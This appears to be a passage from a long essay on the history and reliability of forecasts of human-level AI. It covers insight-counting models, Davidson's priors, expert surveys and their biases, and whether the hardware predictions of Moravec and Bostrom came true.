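The example also assumes that AI needs a handful of large discoveries. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, disputed this in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. He argued that most progress, in AI as in the rest of the economy, comes from many small improvements. He also argued that an intelligent machine would need a large stock of knowledge and skills more than a brilliant design, which is why he admired Cyc.

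Yudkowsky replied that a few design changes can make an enormous difference. Human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, and evolution had little time to change them, but only humans went to the Moon. Hanson thought culture explained much of this gap, because people can pass on what they learn and build up knowledge over generations.

If Hanson is right, an expected discovery is one of hundreds and should shorten a forecast very little. On Yudkowsky's view, a single discovery could shorten it by decades, but its timing would be much harder to predict. Language models partly support both views. One general method of learning replaced many specialised programs, as Yudkowsky would have expected, but the models needed to learn from a vast amount of human knowledge, and developers improved them through years of smaller changes.

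Computer graphics is a good example of progress in Hanson's style. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* describes the film shows at SIGGRAPH, the field's annual conference, in the 1980s and 1990s. Each year's films had some important component that the previous year's lacked, such as shadows or diffuse lighting. A viewer could have correctly named the most obvious thing missing from any of these films, but would have been wrong to think it was the last thing missing. The essay raises the question of whether AI will go the same way, and people looking back at the end will be unable to find any key insights.

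The Median Group, a research organisation, built an interactive forecasting model that counts such advances. According to *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*, the model assumes that AI progresses by accumulating insights, defined as fundamental advances in understanding that improve what machines can do without using more resources. This definition is meant to separate insights from gains made by spending more on computing.

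Anyone who counts insights in this way also needs to know how many AI requires in total. Suppose researchers have had 60 insights in 60 years and continue at the same pace. If AI needs 80, they will finish in 20 years, and if it needs 160, they will take a century. The historical record gives the number so far and the pace, but not the total. Insights are also hard to define, because some are valuable mainly for letting researchers use more computing power. A method that does nothing for a small program but a great deal for a large one is hard to classify as either an insight or a gain from computing power.

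### Estimating without a list

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) estimated the probability of human-level AI by the end of 2036 without asking what is missing. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and afterwards learned only how much effort people were putting into AI and that nobody had yet succeeded, and he asked what probability this person should give. He used a demanding definition of human-level AI, which required programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

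One approach uses Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success in the next year at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* years of failure. Counting from the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, there had been 64 years of failure by 2020, so the chance was 1/66 in the next year and about 20% by 2036. But the same rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten, which would have seemed absurdly high even to the researchers at Dartmouth.

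Davidson therefore started from a much lower chance. If the chance in the first year is 1/*N*, then in the version he preferred it falls to 1/(*N* + *n*) after *n* failures. To choose *N*, he compared AI with other things that people had tried to achieve:

- He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientists and engineers had reached, which took a median of 75 years. Counted from 1956, that would end in 2031. All 11 efforts succeeded, though, so he allowed for the failures that the list leaves out and got 1/300.
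- Technologies that transform work and society are very rare, which suggested a chance below 1/130.
- The mathematical conjectures gave about 1/170, but he considered them the least informative comparison.

He settled on a 1/300 chance of success in the first year, which amounts to a 25% chance in the first century of work. After 64 years of failure, the chance for the next year falls to 1/364, which gives about a 4% chance of success by 2036.

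The 64 failures hardly changed the estimate, because someone who expects a project to take centuries learns little from a few unsuccessful decades. Unlike Bostrom's argument about AI's past failures, this one does not assume that slow computers caused them.

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to Davidson's report, called the method "useless" because there was no clear "first trial" whose probability anyone could sensibly estimate. This is a fair complaint about the first year, but Davidson chose his first-trial probability mostly by asking how likely success was over 50 or 100 years. He acknowledged that these were still guesses and thought a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

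He also tried a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order, as in the worked example. The yearly chance of success is very low at first, rises to a peak and slowly declines. After about fifty years of effort, it was within a factor of two of the simpler model's. In a related model, AI consists of 100 separate parts. With a starting chance of 1/300, this raised the probability of success by 2036 from 4.2% to 6.9%. The increase occurred because he kept the probability of success in the first century the same, and less of it now fell in the early years.

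A project with more steps should take longer, but these results still make sense because the person in isolation does not know how many steps are left, and there might be only one. A sceptic therefore has to argue that several steps remain, not just that AI is complicated, and an optimist has to argue that only one does. Both have to look at what current programs can and cannot do, which is evidence that Davidson left out.

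He acknowledged that for some people this was the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought it might rule out human-level AI for the next five years, which would lower his final estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. Programs have since become far more capable, so a forecaster who started from his figure today would have good reason to raise it.

### When AI does the research

That final 8% was twice what he got by counting years, because he also counted effort. In one version, he treated each 1% increase in the total AI research ever done as a new chance of success. He expected the total to grow by about 11% a year, which gives about ten chances a year. In another, he counted growth in the computing power developers use. His central estimates for 2036 were 8% for research effort and 15% for computing power.

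Counting effort matters more once AI systems do some of the research. If their work raised the growth of total research from 11% to 22% a year, the field would get about twenty chances a year instead of ten, and the constant yearly rate in the worked example would be too pessimistic. The rate could also fall because researchers may make the easiest discoveries first, which Muehlhauser listed among the developments that could upset a forecast.

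Mathematics now offers some direct evidence. AI models solved more than half of the research problems in the First Proof test, with varying degrees of independence, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). On 1 August, OpenAI announced that its then-unreleased model Astra had made ten further advances, including solutions to three problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Noga Alon of Princeton University, who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that such models were "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

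Scientific American described most of AI's help with these problems as an improved literature search, in which a model finds an answer that somebody has already published. It also reported at least two cases in which a model produced an original proof with little human input. The searches speed up research, but only where the answer already exists.

The half-life of 117 years comes from a period when people did nearly all the work, so it may be a poor guide to how long today's open conjectures will last. It is less clear how much faster AI researchers will make discoveries about AI. A mathematician can often check a proof without an experiment, but an AI researcher usually has to train a model to see whether a new training method works. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments, a machine that supplied ideas instantly would only double their speed.

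Suppose that in the worked example each discovery makes AI better at research and so doubles the rate of the next. The three rates are then 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 a year, and the median wait falls from 26.7 years to 14.9. This shortens the wait by about twelve years, whereas learning that the first discovery was close shortened it by eight.

Forecasters who model this effect in detail have found their dates just as sensitive to it. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding roughly three to five years later than the group's April 2025 model. Most of the change came from modeling differently how AI speeds up AI research, which moved the forecast more than all the new evidence from those months.

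## Whether forecasters as a group expect AI too early

Many people think AI forecasters tend to name dates that are too early, and the failed predictions of the 1950s and 1960s seem to support this view. If it is right, a reader who can't judge a forecaster's reasoning can still add some years to the forecast.

Failed predictions can't settle whether forecasters as a group expect AI too early. Until human-level AI arrives, a forecast can be proven wrong only if its date has passed. I. J. Good's guess of 1978 had failed by 1979. A forecast of 2150 may be a century too late, but nobody can tell yet. All the known errors would therefore be early ones even if forecasters were late just as often.

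### What remains from the 1990s

The evidence for the late 1990s is especially limited. Muehlhauser knew of no survey between 1972 and 2005 that asked experts when human-level AI would arrive, so nobody knows what a typical AI researcher of 1998 would have answered. Moravec's remark that many veterans scoffed at the idea of intelligent machines within decades is some evidence, but he was arguing against those veterans.

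The alternative is to study published forecasts. Muehlhauser sorted a collection of 65 into four categories. Eighteen came from the 1990s circle of futurists, 23 from interviews by the transhumanist Alexander Kruel in 2011 and 2012, five from the earliest AI scientists, and probably 19 from other sources. He gives the last figure as 29, but that would make 75 in all, and 19 also fits his remark that the first three categories hold about 70% of the collection.

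Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) commissioned the search for these forecasts and had also created the website where most of Kruel's interviews were published. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers with other contacts, such as machine learning researchers, would have found a rather different set. In his own reading, he came across several suitable forecasts that were missing from the collection.

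### What governments asked

Governments surveyed experts about technology in these years, usually by the Delphi method, in which experts say when they expect each of a long list of developments, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. Japan has done this about every five years since 1971. *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997), from Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), covered 1,072 topics and the period up to 2025. A few topics concerned how close computer chips could come to human abilities such as recognising speech, interpreting between languages, keeping house and understanding emotions.

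Hardly any of the topics mentioned AI by name. Two of the institute's researchers searched every round since 1987 for the term and found it in ten topics from the 1997 round (岸本 and 富澤, 2025, *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*). The ones they describe are narrow, such as a system that keeps ships from colliding, a remote-controlled farm robot and an unmanned vessel for exploring the deep sea. The 1987 and 1992 rounds had included an AI that imitates the brain's thought process, which is closer to human-level intelligence. The 2010 round had no AI topics, and the 2025 round had 44, including a general-purpose AI that outperforms specialists.

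Japan and Germany ran a smaller but more detailed survey together in the mid-1990s. Satoh, Taguchi and Kuwabara report in *Japanese and German Technology Forecast Survey (Mini-Delphi)* that the experts expected about 85% of its 14 AI topics to come about between 2003 and 2010. The experts were right about some of the easier ones, such as people being able to search the world's data within minutes by about 2003. If they placed software that writes practical programs from a specification in the same period as nearly all the other topics, they were more than a decade early.

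The same survey had 18 topics on the brain, which can be compared with Bostrom's guess of 2012 for the brain's basic principles. The topic closest to his learning rules was how changes in the connections between neurons relate to memory. The Japanese experts expected an answer in 2008 and the Germans in 2009. Both groups expected that by 2020 the specialists would explain how the brain's activity produces ideas. So Bostrom was no more optimistic than the specialists on the point that mattered most to him. Neuroscientists had not agreed on a set of learning rules by 2012, so the specialists were probably too early as well. Their forecasts are useful here because they were asked for dates and had not volunteered them.

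*未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023), a follow-up study by 未来工学研究所 for NISTEP, reports that assessors had judged about two-thirds of the topics in past Japanese Delphi surveys to be fully or partly realised, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the experts were usually wrong. However, that figure covers every field of science and technology, and a topic could count even if it came about years after the expected date.

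### The collected forecasts

MIRI's searchers found 257 predictions about AI, and in 2012 Armstrong and Sotala analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level machines. AI Impacts revised this set to 65, as its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* explains. The editors removed duplicates, the results of large surveys, and forecasts that did not seem to be about general AI. They kept only one forecast when a person had made several within ten years, and they added a few that the searchers had missed.

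They then converted each statement into the earliest year for which it implies that AI is more likely than not. "AI will arrive in about 2045" becomes 2045. A statement that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 becomes 3000, although the forecaster may have expected AI much sooner. The recorded dates are therefore sometimes later than the ones forecasters had in mind.

The table gives the median year for each group, with the number of forecasts in brackets. "AGI researchers" are people who work specifically on artificial general intelligence.

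| Forecast made | AGI researchers | Other AI researchers | Futurists | Others | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | none | 1988 (7) | 2031 (8) | 2036 (3) | 2024 |
| Since 2000 | 2033 (13) | 2051 (16) | 2030 (6) | 2101 (6) | 2042 |

The median of 1988 is weak evidence of what forecasters expected in the 1990s, because it comes from seven forecasts, most of them made in the field's first decades, when the 1980s were still years away. The futurists' median of 2031 is better evidence, though it rests on only eight forecasts.

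The overall median moved from 2024 to 2042, but the forecasts behind the second figure were also made later. Measured in years ahead, the forecasts from before and after 2000 are similar. The share of people who expected AI within any given number of years differs between the two periods by at most about 15 percentage points, a gap that could easily arise by chance. The very early forecasts are an exception, as all six from before 1980 were shorter than the collection's median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so one time in 64.

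AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* considers whether this similarity is a problem. If people in 1975 and 2005 both say AI is thirty years away, they may have learned nothing in between, or they may have sensibly assumed a constant rate of discovery, which would give the same answer both times. The comparison is also limited because most of the 65 forecasts were made within about twenty years of one another.

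### The spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. People often cited it as a reason to ignore AI researchers' forecasts. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert.

The dataset had columns for how each person had arrived at a date, such as by a model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority". The "expert authority" column seems to have covered experts who relied on their own intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that somebody had apparently read this column as a list of experts. It marked 62 forecasts and left 33 unmarked, the same numbers as the experts and non-experts in Armstrong and Sotala's paper. Armstrong and Sotala both agreed that this was probably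 what had happened.

As a result, the paper partly compared people with themselves. Moravec, Kurzweil and Good were each in both groups, depending on whether they had given reasons for the particular forecast. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, was classed as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was classed as an expert.

Grace saw only about ten obviously misplaced entries among the 95, although another thirty were doubtful for other reasons. When the entries are sorted properly, the groups do differ, and since 2000 the median AI researcher has named a date 18 years later than the median AGI researcher. The gap doesn't show which group is right. Even a perfect spreadsheet could only have shown whether experts and non-experts named similar dates, not whether those dates were accurate.

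Armstrong and Sotala had two other reasons to distrust experts on this question, and the error affects neither reason. People judge well when they get quick feedback on their mistakes, and someone who forecasts human-level AI gets almost none. The experts' forecasts also often differ by fifty years, so many of the forecasts must be wrong by decades.

### Dates within the forecaster's lifetime

A popular explanation for early dates is that people want to live to see intelligent machines, perhaps because they hope the machines will save them from dying. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. The strict form of the law is that people expect AI to arrive just before they die.

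Armstrong and Sotala tested this on 55 forecasts for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts measured the correlation between forecasters' ages and how long they expected to wait for AI. If the law were true, the correlation should be strongly negative, because a thirty-year-old would expect a much longer wait than a sixty-year-old. It was −0.017, which is practically zero.

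The second test also counts against the looser claim that people prefer dates they will live to see, because older people would then choose nearer dates. Some individuals may still forecast this way, but a reader can't correct for it by checking the forecaster's age.

### People who volunteer a date and people who are asked

Better evidence supports a bias that comes from who speaks up. Someone who thinks AI will arrive in twenty years has more reason to write an article about it than someone who thinks it is a century away, because they have something exciting to announce and may want to warn people or raise money. Published forecasts would then tend to be too early even if opinion in the field was not.

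AI Impacts compared seven surveys with the published forecasts of similar groups and reported that the survey dates were later by about a decade. The survey's median date was later in three cases, by 7, 11 and 23 years, and two years earlier in one. The other three fell within the range of the published forecasts. The direction of the difference is believable. The four measurable differences average about ten years, but that figure is rough, because the 23-year difference comes from a survey of only 26 people and the interviews by Kruel count both as surveys and as published statements.

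The gap could also be larger than it looks. Survey respondents usually give the year by which they think AI is as likely as not to arrive, while a published statement may mention a later year because its author happened to be writing about that year.

Surveys have their own selection problem. AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* (2017) points out that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to make it their career. A survey of AI researchers would therefore give earlier dates than a survey of equally well-informed people in other fields, and a survey at a conference on general AI would give even earlier ones. The AGI researchers did give earlier dates, which fits this explanation, but they may also know more about the subject.

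This suggests that the dates between 2020 and 2035 published in the 1990s were earlier than most researchers would have given at the time. Without a survey from those years, nobody can say how much earlier.

The only early survey contradicts the belief that everyone in the field used to be wildly optimistic. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Of those who answered, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years, and 42% in more than fifty.

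Grace notes in *Michie and overoptimism* (2015) that the median answer in Michie's survey was fifty years, further ahead than in almost every survey since. The questionnaire seems to have offered only five options, so some people who chose fifty years may have been thinking of thirty-five. Still, the survey's 63 answers are a much larger sample than the eleven published forecasts from before 1980 in the original MIRI collection.

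When Grace wrote this, only about a quarter of Michie's respondents had turned out to be wrong. The fifty-year mark passed in 2022, still without human-level AI, so about three-fifths of them had predicted it too early. The other two-fifths may still be right. If human-level AI arrives in the early 2030s, the median answer will have been about ten years too early over a span of about sixty years, which is a good result for a forecast of that length.

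But Michie's respondents had already watched the field struggle for sixteen years. Their answers are evidence that researchers had become cautious by 1972, before the Lighthill report. They are weak evidence of what the same people would have said in 1960.

### Always twenty years away

According to an old joke, AI is always twenty years away. A forecast of about twenty years is convenient for a researcher because it is near enough to make the work sound important, but nobody can check it until the researcher is close to retirement.

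Armstrong and Sotala found that 34 of their 95 forecasts (36%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. This share does not depend on how the experts are sorted. After the error was discovered, Armstrong grouped the forecasts better and used a somewhat wider range of years.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
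| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are very small: the percentages would fit 13, 22, 15 and 8 people, so the 54% would be seven AGI researchers. Armstrong thought that every group except "others" still clearly tended to choose 10 to 25 years. Nearly three-quarters of the AI researchers named some other period, so for them this means only that they chose 10 to 25 years more often than other periods of the same length.

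The claim has become stronger as others have repeated it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation that language models mostly drafted and people checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe a "moving horizon" bias, in which forecasters tend to place AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead "regardless of when asked". They cite Armstrong and Sotala and add that the finding rests on a limited dataset. But Armstrong and Sotala themselves called their evidence weak, and about two-thirds of the forecasts they collected fell outside that 15-to-25-year range.

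The words "regardless of when asked" are harder to justify. As evidence that people had not changed how they forecast, Armstrong and Sotala noted that 15 failed forecasts looked much like the whole collection. AI Impacts found a flaw in this comparison. Suppose that for decades equal numbers of people have said ten, twenty and thirty years. The ten-year forecasts fail first, so at any moment short forecasts will make up a larger share of the failures than of the whole collection. If the two groups look alike, recent forecasters must be choosing shorter periods than earlier ones did, which means that people have changed how they forecast.

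Some of the best-known forecasters kept the same date as the years passed. Moravec expected affordable human-level hardware by about 2030 in both the mid-1980s and 1998, and Legg still says 2028. Among the futurists in the collection, the median date was 2031 in forecasts made before 2000 and 2030 in later ones. Forecasters who always expected AI to be the same number of years away would have moved their dates several years later.

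Surveys also allow a test, because they record what groups of people predicted in different years. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in 2019 and compared the results with those of a 2016 survey. Sarma and colleagues report the later surveys and the forecasts on Metaculus, a website where thousands of people predict events and get scores for accuracy. The table adds the 1972 survey and the poll by Müller and Bostrom.

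| Year | Who answered | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Computer scientists | 2022 | 50 |
| 2012–13 | AI experts | 2040 | about 27 |
| 2016 | Machine learning researchers | 2058 | 42 |
| 2019 | Machine learning researchers | 2060 | 41 |
| 2020 | Metaculus | about 2070 | about 50 |
| 2022 | AI researchers | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | AI researchers | 2047 | 24 |
| Early 2026 | Metaculus | about 2033 | about 7 |

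The definition of human-level AI varies from row to row, so small differences mean little. But the distances range from 7 to 50 years, and only one of the eight is between 15 and 25.

### Forecasts that were too late

In the 2020s, forecasters have more often moved their dates earlier. The median on Metaculus fell by about 37 years between 2020 and early 2026, and the median in surveys of researchers fell by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. Cotra's 2020 forecast, based on computing power, gave a median of 2050, but Sarma and colleagues report that similar models with newer data now give a central estimate of around 2030.

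An unbiased forecaster should be surprised in both directions, and so should move the date later about as often as earlier. A long run of moves to earlier dates suggests that the previous forecasts were too late. But most of these forecasters were reacting to the same few language models, so they may have had one big surprise rather than many separate ones. They may also have overreacted to it.

Forecasts of test results are easier to check, because the results arrive within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly questions a panel of AI experts, says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent results on AI benchmarks suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel answers set questions, so the bias towards exciting announcements should affect its forecasts less.

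Forecasters who underestimate AI test scores could easily still be too early in predicting human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do most intellectual work. Sarma and colleagues warn that some models have seen test questions during training, and that developers may tune a model to a particular test. The score then rises faster than the ability it is supposed to measure.

Researchers do not seem to connect their forecasts for individual milestones very closely with their forecasts for human-level AI. In 2016 they expected an AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059. In 2019 they said 2034, and they brought several other milestones forward too, yet their date for human-level AI barely moved. Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 49 of the 2016 respondents again, and that group's date had moved from 2062 to 2076. The group is too small for the change to be statistically significant,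 but it gives no sign that faster progress on the milestones had made them expect human-level AI sooner.

The most recent forecasts are still far apart. In July 2026, Metaculus listed a median of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives a median of 2050 for its experts and 2047 for its superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on shorter-term questions.

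Part of the gap comes from what each group was asked. Metaculus needs checkable criteria, and Sarma and colleagues think this sets a lower bar than many definitions of AGI. The institute's panel forecast when a system would be better than nine out of ten professionals at every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the median date would be even later.

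The same people can give very different answers to similar questions. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for the full automation of human labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the time it takes to put machines to work, but Zhang and colleagues found that wording alone had a large effect. They asked some respondents for the year by which AI would have a given probability, and others for the probability for a given year. Asking for the year produced waits 57% shorter. Adding ten years to correct for optimism is a smaller adjustment than that, and it helps to check first which question the forecaster was answering.

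## Whether computers reached the forecast power on time, and what followed

Forecasts of human-level AI are still hard to score, but the dates given in most of the 1990s forecasts of computing power have passed, and those forecasts were generally accurate. Supercomputers passed the lower estimate of the brain's computing power in 2005, yet no human-level AI followed within a decade.

### Forecast dates and actual dates

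In October 2005 Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L, then the fastest supercomputer, had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, which was within the range he had forecast. Moravec's 1988 forecast of 10^13 operations per second for $10 million came true several years early. Moravec noted that by April 2004 Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10^13.

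| Computing power (ops) | Forecaster | Forecast date | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 for $10 million | Moravec, 1988 | before 2010 | by 2004, for about $6 million |
| 10^14, fastest supercomputer | Bostrom, 1998 | 2004 to 2008 | 2005 |
| 10^17, fastest supercomputer | Bostrom, 1998 | 2015 to 2024 | 2018 |
| 10^14 for $1,000 | Moravec, 1998 | 2020s | about 2018 to 2025, depending on the arithmetic |
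| 2 × 10^16 for $1,000 | Kurzweil, 2001 | 2023 | not yet |

The entries for $1,000 machines are rougher than the others, because they rest on advertised speeds and list prices.

The American supercomputer Summit passed 10^17 ops in June 2018, on the test engineers use to rank supercomputers. The record speed had doubled about every 12.6 months between Bostrom's starting point in 1997 and Blue Gene/L in 2005, but only about every 17 months from then until Summit. At the earlier pace, a machine would have reached 10^17 in late 2014. Bostrom's range was wide enough to include the later date. He was briefly too optimistic in August 2000, when he wrote that hardware was moving faster than expected and that IBM planned a machine of over 10^15 ops for about 2005. IBM's machine that year was about a quarter as fast.

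Moravec's $1,000 computer arrived as a graphics card, a processor designed for drawing images that also suits neural networks. Around 2018, a card at about that price could do 10^14 operations per second at low precision, using numbers of only a few digits. At ordinary precision, a card with a list price of $2,000 reached that speed in 2025. Inflation had roughly halved the value of the dollar since 1998, so $2,000 was close to Moravec's price, although it doesn't include the rest of the computer.

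Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was two hundred times higher, yet he still expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. That year, $1,000 graphics cards were dozens of times too slow, even at low precision.

### What counts as an operation

These comparisons mix several units. Moravec counted instructions, the individual steps of a program, while supercomputer rankings count floating-point operations, which are additions and multiplications of numbers with fractional parts. There is no fixed ratio between the two, because one instruction can start many multiplications, and many instructions do no arithmetic and only move data or compare two values.

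A machine also rarely works at its highest speed. The ranking test solves an enormous set of linear equations, which keeps the processors busy. A program that often waits for data from memory runs much more slowly on the same machine.

The most serious mismatch is between general and specialised machines. Moravec pointed out that Deep Blue's general-purpose power was only about 1,000 MIPS, a three-thousandth of its effective power at chess. His forecast was for a universal computer, which he thought might need ten or more times the resources of a machine specialised for one task. By that standard, his date of 2030 will probably prove too early. A desktop processor with 16 cores, each completing four instructions per cycle at 5 billion cycles a second, performs 320,000 MIPS, about a three-hundredth of the power he forecast. At one doubling every 18 months, closing that gap would take another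 twelve years.

Graphics cards are still the fairer test for AI, because a neural network's computation is mostly multiplication and addition and can therefore use nearly all of a card's specialised power.

### Why no human-level machine followed

Moravec had predicted that AI researchers would not get to use supercomputers, and in 2005 they mostly didn't. He wrote in 2004 that machines faster than 10^13 ops were not available for robotics. His company, Seegrid, was building vehicles that steered by sight with about 10^9 ops on board, which by his figures matched the brainpower of a guppy. The supercomputer Blue Gene/L was 260,000 times as fast as the computers on these vehicles.

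Researchers gained access to the forecast computing power about when Bostrom had expected. In 2012 AlexNet, an image-recognition program that helped persuade the field to adopt neural networks, was trained on two graphics cards with a combined speed of about 3 × 10^12 operations per second. By 2016 DeepMind was running AlphaGo on more than a hundred cards, which together exceeded 10^14. Lack of access to computing power therefore explains roughly ten years of the delay, but not why AlphaGo could only play Go.

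Another explanation is that 10^14 was too low. Most later estimates are higher, though not enormously. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that a machine would need more than 10^21. Cotra's report of the same year used about 10^16. Supercomputers reached 10^15 in 2008 and 10^16 in 2011, so using these estimates instead of 10^14 delays the date when they matched the brain's estimated power by only three to six years. An estimate near the top of Carlsmith's range would resolve the puzzle, but he thought such a figure unlikely.

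Yudkowsky thinks the brain's computing power is, if anything, more than an AI would need. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he points out that the brain uses about half a million times as much energy for its computation as physics requires. He doubts that evolution did much better with the software for general intelligence, which is far newer than neurons. He allows that biology could still surprise us, for example if chemical changes inside neurons turned out to do a lot of computing. But his argument is about what a perfect engineer could build, so we can infer little from it about what engineers were able to build in 2005.

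The remaining possibility, suggested by McCarthy, is that hardware was never the limit. Yudkowsky imagines Moravec arguing that evolution had no foresight, so engineers with as much computing power as evolution needed should be able to work out the rest. Yudkowsky replies that, if so, supercomputers should already match the vision and agility of spiders.

Yudkowsky's best evidence comes from a contest that Netflix, the film-rental company, began in 2006 for predicting how customers would rate films. The leading entry of 2007 averaged the results of 107 models. A programmer today would wonder why the team did not train one larger model. Yudkowsky explains that wider neural networks helped little at the time and deeper ones did not work, so there was no standard way to use much more computing power to get a better answer. Giving the team the Blue Gene/L supercomputer would probably not have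 improved its results much.

Chess shows how hard it is to separate the effects of hardware and software. A commenter on the essay compared the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship with a modern one. Modern software could have won with about a fiftieth of the computing power, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning far more than a thousandfold. On that evidence, hardware mattered more. But software looks much more important if the goal is to match the programs of 2015, because the old program hardly improves on a faster machine.

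Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested that each method improves with more computing power up to a point and then levels off, and that new methods help mainly by leveling off later. This fits both results, as well as the Netflix contest. In 2005 the known methods could not make use of all the computing power available, so progress depended on new ideas. Once researchers could train deep networks, after about 2012, more computing power brought better results again.

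### Training a system and running it

The 1990s estimates left out the cost of training, which goes a long way towards explaining the delay.

A machine that does 10^14 operations per second performs about 3 × 10^21 in a year. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). That would have taken the 10^14 machine 32 years, and it would have taken Blue Gene/L 12 years at full speed without a break. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these figures, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations and that some later models took more. Training GPT-4 would have taken the 10^14 machine more than 6,000 years.

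Running a finished system takes much less computation than training it. GPT-3 has 175 billion adjustable connections and needs about two operations for each, or 3.5 × 10^11 in total, to produce one word or piece of a word. A machine performing 10^14 operations a second, with enough memory, could in principle produce nearly 300 pieces a second, faster than anyone can read. Moravec's figure would have been a good estimate of the hardware needed to use such a program, but a very poor guide to when somebody could make one.

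Yudkowsky defends the forecasters of the time against the charge that they missed something obvious. At the time of Moravec's 1988 book, a programmer wrote a chess program and then ran it, and nobody could train a network more than a few layers deep. In 1999, Yudkowsky himself expected an intelligent machine to learn a lot, but to do so while it was thinking rather than in a separate phase beforehand.

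Moravec deserves more credit than this defence gives him. By 1998 he expected a separate training phase, on factory computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robot's own. If the robot's computer ran at 10^14 operations per second, the factory machine would run at 10^17 and perform about 3 × 10^24 operations in a year. That is thirty times what GPT-3's training took and about a seventh of what GPT-4's took. The fastest supercomputer reached 10^17 operations per second in 2018, two years before GPT-3. If Moravec had based his dates on the factory machine instead of the robot's computer, he would have had a fair estimate of when large-scale training could begin. But he mentioned the factory machine only in passing and did not use it in his forecast.

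The computation used in training does not explain everything, because people learn too. Training GPT-3 took roughly as many operations as a brain performs in thirty years, using Moravec's estimate of 10^14 per second for the brain. GPT-3 could not do most intellectual work as well as a thirty-year-old, so if that estimate is right, its makers got less from the same amount of computation.

Methods have also improved. Alexander reports an Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms make training about three times as efficient each year, which compounds to a factor of 243 from 2020 to 2025. If the whole gain applied to a model like GPT-3, Blue Gene/L could train one in about 18 days instead of 12 years. So McCarthy may have been partly right about the computers of 2005, which could perhaps have done remarkable things with the methods of 2025.

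But researchers found those methods by trying ideas on much faster machines, and some of the improvements help only very large models. Probably no one could have worked them all out on the computers AI laboratories had in 2005. The online text that language models learn from was also much scarcer then.

### Yudkowsky's criticism and the replies

Yudkowsky published *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* on 1 December 2021, largely in answer to Cotra's report. Cotra had estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Alexander's review, *Biological Anchors* (2022). Her estimate included the computation needed for training, but Yudkowsky argued that the approach still failed because no calculation that starts from biology can give a date.

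He reasons that, at any time, some amount of computing power would be enough to build AI with what researchers then know. This amount falls as they learn more, while the amount they can buy rises, and AI becomes possible when the two meet. The brain shows how much computing power evolution needed, but engineers work so differently that this figure is almost useless for predicting how much they will need in a given year.

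Yudkowsky compares computing power to electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thinks it is just as arbitrary to predict that AI will arrive when computers match the number of operations a brain performs, and that this seems more sensible only because people know less about how brains use operations than about how brains use energy.

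I think the analogy between computing speed and power consumption goes too far. By 1998 researchers had seen programs for chess, speech and vision improve for decades as computers did more operations per second, but they had not seen programs improve because a computer drew more power. A count of operations is therefore useful evidence, though too weak to forecast a specific year.

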